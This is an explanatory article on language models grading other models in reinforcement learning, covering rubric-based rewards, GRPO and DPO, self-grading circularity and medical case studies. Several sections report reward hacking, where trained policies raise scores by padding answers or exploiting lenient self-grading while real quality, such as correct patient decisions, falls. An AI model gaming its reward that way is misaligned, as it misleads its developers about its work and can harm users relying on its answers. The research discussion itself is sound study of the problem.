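# Language models as graders in training: rubric rewards, self-critique and the risk of circularity

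## What does it mean for one language model to grade another?

A language model acts as a grader when developers use its verdict on a text as a reward in training. The text usually comes from a second model, the one being trained, but it can come from the grader itself. Many papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers also use such verdicts to compare finished models, where a mistaken verdict makes one number in a table wrong. A mistaken verdict does more harm in training, because the model learns to produce whatever earned it.

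### The training loop

Developers first train a language model on a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model will continue any text but won't reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this stage. It completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some legislation and scraps of web pages.

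Developers first correct this with examples of questions and good answers. Then they turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and receives a number for each. Take the prompt "Write an email asking my landlord to repair the heating". One turn of the loop goes as follows:

1. The model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes an email. It picks each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same prompt gives a different email.
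2. A person, a program or another model reads the email and returns a number, the reward.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token is. The tokens of a high-scoring email become more probable, and those of a low-scoring email less so.
4. The policy, now slightly different, takes the next batch of prompts.

A run may repeat this many thousands of times. The policy never receives a correct email or an explanation for a low score. A grader may well list an answer's particular strengths and failures, but *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that standard training keeps only the final score.

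So the reward has to represent everything the developer wants, which it never does perfectly. If the scorer rates long emails too highly, the policy learns to write longer emails. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the developer meant to measure. A common precaution is to penalise the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of its starting weights. This limits how far the policy can exploit a flawed reward, but it doesn't correct the reward.

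### Where the score comes from

The most direct source of feedback is a person who reads two emails and says which is better, but training can require a lot of these judgments. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a fairly small experiment with 6,400 medical questions and eight answers to each, or 51,200 answers in a single pass. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, and one piece of feedback from a leading model costs under a cent. At those prices, the pass would cost upwards of $50,000 with people and at most about $500 with a model. Training would also have to wait for people to reply at every step, and for medical questions they would probably have to be doctors.

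OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, set the standard way around this problem. OpenAI collected human comparisons of answers once, trained a second model to predict them, and used that reward model to score every answer during training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is fast and cheap to run, but it returns only a number, so nobody can see which quality earned the score. Wolfe adds in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that it can learn to reward incidental features of the data, such as length and formatting. A developer who changes their mind about what makes a good email also has to collect new comparisons.

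For some tasks, a program can do the scoring, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running code against a set of tests. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward, and Wolfe credits it with much of the recent progress in models that reason at length before answering. A fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned model of human taste, so developers can train for longer before the policy starts exploiting the reward. But this approach only works for tasks that *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls verifiable, where correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth. A program can check that the email to the landlord has under 200 words and contains "heating", but not whether it is firm without being rude.

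Medical advice and creative writing are hard to check automatically. Two good replies to a question about chest pain may share few words, and a story has no answer key. According to Wolfe, this is why older automatic measures, which counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, agreed poorly with human preferences. The remaining option is to describe a good answer in ordinary language and have a capable language model grade the policy's answer against that description. The developer can change the standard by editing the prompt. Anthropic used this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model chose between answers using written principles.

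Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. This difference matters a great deal in training because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of examples, while consistent errors can push the policy in one direction. Wolfe lists several biases that researchers have found in language-model graders, including a preference for long answers, sensitivity to the order of the two answers being compared, poor judgement on questions the grader could not itself solve, and a tendency to favour its own writing.

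Developers can combine these sources. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to simulate the environments in which AI agents act, takes part of the reward from a language model and part from a rule-based check, because a grader's biases cannot affect the check. Models have not entirely replaced people, and Lambert reports that many companies still regard their human data as a major technical advantage.

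### Turning verdicts into changed weights

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of two algorithms that come up often in this field. It has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four emails to the landlord score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so GRPO makes the last two more probable and the first two less, with the strongest effect on the emails that scored 0.2 and 0.8. It also divides by the spread of the scores, so that groups with large and small differences count on a similar scale. Only differences within the group matter, so adding 0.2 to every score changes nothing. But if the grader adds 0.2 only to emails that cite a law, the policy learns to cite laws. If all four emails get full marks, the policy learns nothing from them,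 even if one is plainly better.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, instead of on scores. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. Both answers can become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. In the basic version, the developer assembles all the pairs in advance, often from the outputs of several models, and the grader only picks the better answer in each. This makes DPO much simpler and cheaper to run than reinforcement learning, though Lambert judges that it performs slightly worse in direct comparisons.

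### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A grader can give an answer one overall score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their graders rate each answer from 0 to 9. Many answers would tie on a ten-point scale, so they averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability that the grader assigned to it, instead of using the single digit the grader wrote. This gives GRPO different rewards, such as 6.3 and 6.8, for answers that might otherwise tie.

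The grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This can catch differences too small to show up in a score, and it produces the pairs that DPO needs. GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer, so the verdicts have to be converted into numbers. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, sets each answer's reward to the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 comparisons, which is why Liu and colleagues mainly used scores.

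Scoring answers individually and comparing them directly often give conflicting results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes graders that give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the first in a direct comparison. Graders can also prefer A to B and B to C, yet not A to C. The developer's choice of grading method therefore partly determines which answers win.

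A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually written for one prompt. For the landlord email, the criteria might be that it says what is broken and since when, requests a repair by a definite date, stays polite, and avoids false legal claims. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. In the medical experiment of *Learning, Fast and Slow*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share satisfied. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, say the advantage is that people can read why an answer scored as it did and change one part of the standard without touching the others. Each mark is still a language model's opinion, but on a narrower question than whether the whole answer is good.

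Some graders also explain in words what is wrong with an answer, and the usual name for these is critics.

### Who does the grading

The grader may be a separate, stronger model. In one set of experiments that Wolfe describes, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers of Qwen-2.5-7B, a much weaker open model. Such a grader can catch mistakes that the policy cannot detect. Stronger graders become harder to find as the policy improves, and a company training the strongest model in the world has none available.

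Alternatively, the developer can save a frozen copy of the policy at the start of training and use it as the grader throughout. The copy has the same knowledge and gaps as the initial policy, but its standard stays fixed while the policy changes.

The policy can also grade itself as it changes, with the same weights writing the emails and scoring them, so every update to the writer also updates the grader. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) made this idea well known. It is attractive because it saves the cost of an external model and because the grader might improve along with the writer. Training with either a frozen copy or the live policy counts as self-grading.

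### Three kinds of circularity

Grading becomes circular when the grade depends on the same model, or the same errors, that it is supposed to correct. This can happen in three separate ways, and the landlord email shows each. Suppose the policy has learned from its training data to tell landlords that the law requires repairs within fourteen days, but there is no such law where this tenant lives.

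A frozen copy of the policy, used as the grader, might prefer the policy's email to a plain, accurate one written by a person because it would have produced the same phrasing and confident legal citation itself. This is self-preference bias, a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. A good model may also rate its own emails highly because they are good, which is not bias. How much harm the bias does depends partly on the algorithm. In GRPO, every email in the group normally comes from the policy, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out, and the harm comes from a larger bonus for the most typical ones. In DPO, with pairs drawn from several models, even an equal bonus for all the policy's emails can decide which email in a pair wins. Lambert similarly notes that in preference data labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4, the preferred answers are slightly more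 likely to come from an OpenAI model or one that writes like it.

If the live policy does the grading, each training update also changes the weights that grade. After the first round, the policy cites the fourteen-day law more often, but the criterion about false legal claims may also have become easier to pass. The same email that earned a 6 last week could earn an 8 today. The reward curve rises, but it doesn't show whether the emails improved or the grading became more lenient. A frozen grader prevents this, though it doesn't address self-preference. Shan and Shao see a similar danger when the rubric changes along with the policy, and warn of "feedback loops, criterion drift, and evaluator dependence".

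The remaining form of circularity arises after training, when the developer uses the grader that supplied the rewards to check whether the emails have improved. That grader will very likely score them higher, since thousands of training steps have moved the policy towards whatever it scores highly. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained earned ever higher rewards from their own grader while a separate, stronger grader marked them down. Using a different model as the grader helps only if that model can detect that the fourteen-day law doesn't exist. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on its own verdicts, graders from two other model families accepted a larger share of its wrong answers. Shared errors seem to be widespread. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models whose mistakes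 were far from independent. The developer needs an outside check to settle whether the landlord's law exists, meaning evidence that does not come from the grader, such as a known answer, a test result or the word of a housing lawyer.

All three problems can occur in a single experiment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small Google Gemma model argues about moral dilemmas and judges its own arguments. The same weights do both, so training also changes the judge. The paper acknowledges that the judge may favour familiar answers. For several measures, the trained model and a larger Gemma model both scored the trained model, and nobody had checked either judge against human ratings on those measures. The two judges agreed on the direction of change but only weakly on individual items. The paper therefore bases its central finding on three measures that need no judge, including how often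 the model's verdict changes when a dilemma is presented differently.

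## How does a stronger model write a rubric?

A person could write four criteria for the landlord email in a few minutes, but a training run may have 20,000 prompts, and each needs a rubric. Developers therefore often have a capable language model write the rubrics before training starts. This model runs only once per prompt, whereas the grader must read every answer the policy produces, so developers can use a much stronger model to write the rubrics than to grade the answers. In the methods described here, the rubric then stays fixed, though other methods revise it as the policy changes.

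### Writing criteria from a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a method that later papers often build on. They collected about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer that stood in for an expert's judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the scientific ones. The researchers told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

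One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for such doses). It then recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly can cause harm. GPT-4o turned this into seven criteria, using four labels:

- Essential: the answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours.
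- Important: it explains why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first.
- Optional: it notes that the patient's blood results indicate severe acidosis.
- Pitfall: it fails to mention the risks of correcting too fast.

Nearly all of these restate the reference answer. In a sample from the science set, however, the reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so o3-mini had to supply six of the seven criteria itself. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". One criterion, with a weight of 4 out of 5, requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility. A policy that questioned the word could therefore score lower than one that treated it as a real term.

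Gunjal and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt for GPT-4o-mini to grade. In the most successful version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. They compared this with three simpler rewards: a rating from 1 to 10 with no rubric, the same rating when the grader could see the reference answer, and a fixed list of four generic criteria for every prompt.

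The medical policy was tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 clinician-written criteria. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the policy trained on plain ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the science policy's advantage was 7%. Both had a small but consistent lead over policies whose grader saw the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the medical policy's answers both in training and on HealthBench, although the test used the clinicians' criteria. The GPQA result is smaller but easier to trust, because the correct options are known.

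### What separates a good criterion from a bad one

The bicarbonate question shows why the generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones. The prompt-specific criterion requires a dose of about 150 mEq over four hours, so GPT-4o-mini only has to check whether the answer contains it. A criterion from the generic list requires that the response "contains correct information without factual errors". To apply that, GPT-4o-mini would have to know the safe dose already, so the criterion gives it little help.

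In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell the model that writes their rubrics to state the expected answer in the criterion, for example "names Ottawa as the capital of Canada" rather than "names the capital of Canada". Each criterion should also test only one thing, because a grader can't sensibly mark "names the first president and says he served two terms" when an answer does only one of the two.

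A rubric this specific can carry over errors from the reference answer. If the reference answer gives the wrong dose, the grader will check every answer against that dose and mark down a policy that gives the correct one.

Pitfalls seem particularly hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them all, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's typical mistakes takes human intuition. The two samples above also show a simpler problem, inconsistent wording. Both pitfalls carry a weight of −1, but only the bicarbonate one describes a fault (not mentioning the risks). The boric acid one describes good behaviour (not making a false assumption), so, read literally, it penalises answers for avoiding the mistake.

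### Contrasting answers that are already good

A correct and specific criterion is useless if every decent answer meets it. *Chasing the Tail* (ICLR 2026) gives the example of a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye who now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, an infected clot in a large vein behind the eyes. Two answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right and each scored 18 out of 20, so GRPO has no score difference to learn from.

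The paper's remedy is to show the rubric's author some strong answers:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A grader scores a pool of answers from strong models and picks the top two.
3. GPT-4.1 reads both, works out what distinguishes them, and adds or rewrites criteria accordingly.
4. The grader scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

For the girl with the eye infection, GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer did so, and after this and a few other changes it scored 25 out of 27, while the other scored 22. But the losing answer explained how the infection could spread from the tear duct to the vein, which the winner left out, and GPT-4.1 could have made that a criterion instead. Comparing answers helps the rubric's author find differences, but the author still needs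 medical knowledge to decide which ones reflect quality.

The effort goes into the best answers because training concentrates on them. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, training boosts an answer that scores 0.9 about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.5 ($e^{9}/e^{5} = e^{4}$). After training, the policy mostly writes answers that the grader ranks near the top.

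Suppose a grader ranks the worse half of all answers correctly but ranks the better half in reverse. It then gives its highest score to a mediocre answer. The policy improves at first, as it stops writing the worst answers, but slides back towards mediocrity as training continues. A grader that reverses the worse half but ranks the better half correctly still leads the policy to the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate that ranking only the top tenth correctly can be nearly enough, assuming the starting model's answers are spread evenly from worst to best.

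Their experimental results mostly support this. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts and counted how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the trained model won 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics with one pair of answers from a weaker Gemini model raised this only to 22.4%, while one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 26.5%. Four pairs of strong answers from a varied group of models raised it to 34.4%. In longer runs, models trained with the prompt-only rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their performance much longer.

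GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided who won, which the paper defends as a way to isolate the effect of the sample answers. The scores on HealthBench's clinician-written criteria are therefore better evidence, and they rose less, from 0.300 to 0.351. Even the refined rubrics were poor at comparing strong answers, the task they were built for. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of these pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

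### When a generated rubric makes grading worse

A grader can also do worse with a rubric than without one. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in reasoning, maths, coding and general knowledge. They also used PPE, a large collection of human preferences from chatbot conversations. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics.

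| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| From the prompt and eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% |

An accuracy of 42.9% is worse than chance. Ties may explain part of this, since both answers often get the same score on broad criteria. Sample answers more than made up for the lost accuracy on JudgeBench, but on PPE, GPT-4o still did slightly better with no rubric.

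Shen and colleagues propose recursive decomposition. If more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, GPT-4o splits it into narrower ones. The method drops duplicates and any criterion that favours an answer from Llama3-8B, a small model, over one from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to 20. A final step gives less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated.

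Accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3% with sample answers from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with Gemini's alone, and only 62.3% with GPT-4o's alone. GPT-4o had also written the answers under comparison, so its samples probably contained many of the same mistakes and offered little contrast. The filter has a related weakness. GPT-4o's answers are usually better than Llama3-8B's, but when GPT-4o makes a mistake that Llama3-8B doesn't, the filter can remove the criterion that catches it.

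Smaller graders can be misled in the same way. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to choose between answers, then gave them rubrics and averaged their accuracy over four benchmarks. Tulu3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.0% without rubrics to 52.8% with rubrics from its own base model, but rose to 70.4% with rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B, which was the better grader without rubrics, rose from 74.7% to 75.6% with its own rubrics and to 78.4% with Qwen3-32B's.

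Bad rubrics made the small models grade worse. On 300 hard pairs, Tulu3-8B scored 50.3% with no rubric, 58.5% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly, and 39.6% with those it had rated poorly. GPT-5 based its ratings partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the other, so some of the gap between the last two scores comes from the rating method. Kawabata and Sugawara then trained graders to discard rubrics that look misleading, which brought Tulu3-8B to 58.3% and Qwen3-8B to 78.5% without help from a larger model.

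The 15-point gain from using Qwen3-32B's rubrics probably overstates how much a stronger rubric writer would help in training. In *C2*, the model is given both answers before it writes the rubric, so it can build its own judgment of which is better into the criteria. It can't do this if it writes the rubric before the policy has answered.

### Physicians and models as authors

Models write worse rubrics than people do, but how much worse depends on what researchers measure. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a very large gap. They assembled 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, and had people write a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22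 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

In one case a user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that makes up a rate of 3%. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, since the pairs here were selected to mislead.

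In training, the gap is much smaller. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions and physicians correct them, then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each version. The model's HealthBench score rose from 40.6% to 46.9% with the drafts and to 51.0% with the corrected rubrics. On the benchmark's hard subset, the drafts achieved nearly all of the gain, raising the score from 5.2% to 21.2%, compared with 22.9% for the corrected rubrics. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained with the uncorrected drafts scored higher, at 85.3% compared with 81.7%.

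The corrections took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2 a question. That is cheap for a medical company but adds up over hundreds of thousands of prompts. GPT-5.1 also had expert help with its drafts, because it was given two answers to each question and told which one at least two of three physicians preferred.

A model may also write a sensible rubric for the wrong purpose. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares rubrics for marking short school answers. In one dataset, the teachers' rubric gives marks for the number and variety of scientific questions a pupil asks, while the model's rubric gives marks for depth of understanding and specific biological concepts. The model had no information about the purpose of the exercise.

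*Baichuan-M2* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. The developers of this medical model trained a dedicated rubric writer and report 92.7% consistency with experts' rubrics on 100 cases. However, the experts picked their rubrics from candidates that the developers' pipeline had generated, and GPT-4.1 judged the consistency.

Some developers have several models write rubrics so that one can supply what another misses. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash draft separate rubrics and a third model merge them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) looks for criteria on which several models agree. Merging keeps a good criterion that only one model proposed, while requiring agreement would tend to remove it. Neither method helps with a requirement that every model omits.

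### Knowledge or the reference answer?

A stronger author might help because it knows more than the policy, or because it has a reference answer to copy from. Gunjal and colleagues tested the two separately. They trained the same policy on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the grader had besides the question and the policy's answer | Policy's score |
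|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric without the reference answer added 8.1 points, the reference answer without a rubric added 7.8, and a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. The rubric and the reference answer therefore each contribute, though their effects overlap. When the model had a reference answer to work from, its rubrics did about as well as the physicians'.

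The rubric writer's own knowledge made less difference than access to a reference answer. A policy trained on rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers scored 34.2%. With rubrics written the same way by Qwen-7B-Instruct, a close relative of the policy, the score was 31.9%. Giving o3-mini the reference answer added 3.5 points, more than the 2.3-point gap between those two. The differences are small and the paper gives no margin of error, so the exact ranking of the rubric writers means little. But a writer not much stronger than the policy was enough to get most of the benefit in this experiment.

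Experts can supply general principles for writing rubrics instead of a reference answer for each prompt. Lyu and colleagues also condensed their corrected rubrics into 119 principles, which physicians approved, and had GPT-5.1 write new rubrics from them. One principle is to avoid a definite diagnosis when a serious problem needs an examination in person. The policy trained with these new rubrics scored 51.1% on HealthBench, level with the one trained on the physicians' corrections. Adding 16,872 new questions, whose rubrics no physician had edited, raised the score to 52.9%.

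## How do verdicts on a rubric become a reward?

A grader that works through a rubric returns a list of verdicts, but GRPO needs a single number for each answer. Developers usually get it by adding up points. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. An answer earns points for every desired criterion it meets and every fault it avoids, and dividing by the total available keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

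$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't.

### A worked example

Suppose the rubric for the landlord email gives 5 points for saying what is broken and since when, 3 for requesting a repair by a definite date, 2 for being polite, and −2 for citing a law that doesn't exist. The absolute weights add up to 12. The policy writes four emails:

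| Email | Says what is broken (+5) | Sets a date (+3) | Polite (+2) | Cites a false law (−2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 10/12 | +0.94 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10/12 | +0.94 |
| C | yes | no | no | no | 7/12 | −0.47 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | 5/12 | −1.41 |

In GRPO, an email's advantage measures how it compares with its group. It is the email's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 8/12 and the standard deviation is about 2.12/12, so A's advantage is (10 − 8)/2.12, or +0.94.

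*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the total positive weight. The rewards become 8/10, 8/10, 5/10 and 3/10, but the advantages stay the same because GRPO cancels any constant shift or change of scale.

Emails A and B tie, although A is rude and B is polite but misinforms the landlord about the law. GRPO reinforces both equally, so the policy doesn't learn from this group which is better. Yes-or-no verdicts make such ties common. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small grader, Mistral-7B, on answers whose correct verdicts were known. With yes-or-no verdicts, it ranked every answer correctly in only 31.4% of groups. When they used the grader's confidence in each "yes" instead, the figure rose to 75.3%.

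When a grader gives confidence scores, the criteria it is surer about have more influence on the reward. If its average score differs by 20 between answers that meet one criterion and answers that don't, but by only 10 for another, the first criterion counts twice as much even when the weights are equal. Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to remove this imbalance, but accuracy fell to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also magnified the noise in the criteria the grader was less sure about.

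A single false verdict can do more damage than a tie. Suppose D mentions only "the problem in the flat", but the grader has read the user's request about the heating and marks D as saying what is broken. D's reward rises to 10/12 and its advantage from −1.41 to +0.58, so training now makes the worst email in the group more probable. The mistake also lowers the other emails' advantages, though their verdicts are the same. A and B drop to +0.58, and C to −1.73.

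Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that correcting one wrong award could reverse an answer's advantage in real training groups. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader awards the points anyway. They also had GPT-5.5 delete the required content from answers that had earned credit for it, and GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time.

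### Adding points or asking for one score

Developers can avoid the formula by asking the grader to read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and used it in their most successful version. They call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and chose its weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. They say such fixed weights may be brittle, though a weighted sum is easier to inspect than an overall score.

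A weighted sum also rewards an answer for every extra criterion it covers, which encourages long answers. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, compares the two methods after 200 training steps. The weighted sum scored 56.2 on HealthBench's hard subset, compared with 50.5 for the overall score. But its answers had grown to about twice the length, and after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8, compared with 31.9 for the overall score. One explanation in the report is that a grader giving an overall score stops raising it once further details no longer change its assessment of the answer.

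Length is probably not the whole problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the verdicts as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, but having the grader judge each answer against the same list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss.

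According to the paper, this happens because points for easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write. Before any training, the researchers checked this by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

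One remedy is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

Grouping can break old ties, but it can also create new ones. In the landlord example, suppose one group requires the email to say what is broken and leave out the false law, and another requires it to give a date and be polite. A, the honest email, now beats B by 7/12 to 5/12. But C ties with A at 7/12, even though it never asks for a repair by any date.

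The choice of formula seems to matter much less when a grader only compares finished answers. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the verdicts fixed and varied the formula that combined them. One alternative weighting gained 0.27 percentage points with one grader, but no alternative beat the plain weighted average with another. The formula probably matters more in training because the policy produces more and more answers that exploit it.

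### Less noise, but credit for incomplete answers

A weighted sum has a statistical advantage over a single verdict. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Cohere, analyses a simple version in which the reward is the share of checklist items the answer meets, and compares it with one yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer.

The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict is at most 1/4. If a grader judges $K$ items and its errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, or about 0.03 for eight items. But one grader's errors on one answer are unlikely to be fully independent. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of 0.3, averaging eight of them leaves 39% of the variance of one verdict, compared with 12.5% if they were independent.

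The disadvantage of rewarding the fraction of requirements met is that incomplete answers earn partial credit. For example, if the instruction is to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these three requirements has failed but still earns 2/3. Dash and colleagues therefore ask which reward produces a training update closer to the ideal one, which would come from giving a fully correct answer 1 and any other answer 0.

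For a fully correct answer, the checklist is at least as good if the grader's true-positive rate is as high on single items as on whole answers. For an incomplete answer, it is at least as good if

$$\bigl(1-q'+(p'+q'-1)\,\Delta\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;1-q$$

Here $\Delta$ is the share of items the answer actually meets. On single items, $p'$ is the share of met items the grader correctly accepts, and $q'$ is the share of unmet items it correctly rejects. On whole answers, $q$ is the share of incomplete answers it correctly rejects. The large bracket is the answer's average reward. Since the ideal reward is 0, the square of the bracket is the error from partial credit, and $1/(4K)$ is the most error that random noise can add. The right-hand side is the error of the single verdict.

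Dash and colleagues measured these rates for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The model recognised 87.3% of the items that answers met but only 47.7% of fully correct answers, so the checklist is much better for correct answers. It rejected 71.7% of unmet items and 66.2% of incomplete answers. At these rates, the checklist is also better for clearly bad answers. If an answer meets a third of a six-item checklist, the error is at most 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the single verdict. The checklist is worse for answers that nearly succeed. If an answer meets two thirds of the items, the error is at least 0.46, however long the checklist.

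This analysis counts any credit for an incomplete answer as an error, which is too strict for GRPO. If every answer in a group fails, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. Partial credit still ranks them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that this is useful early in training, when most answers are imperfect.

Dash and colleagues then trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, with checklists from DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Its score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader and to 85.0% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Training with a program that checked the requirements directly raised it to 88.9%, so the language-model graders achieved most of that gain. These results depend on an external grader. When the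 model graded itself without safeguards, its score fell by about 19 points as its grading became more lenient.

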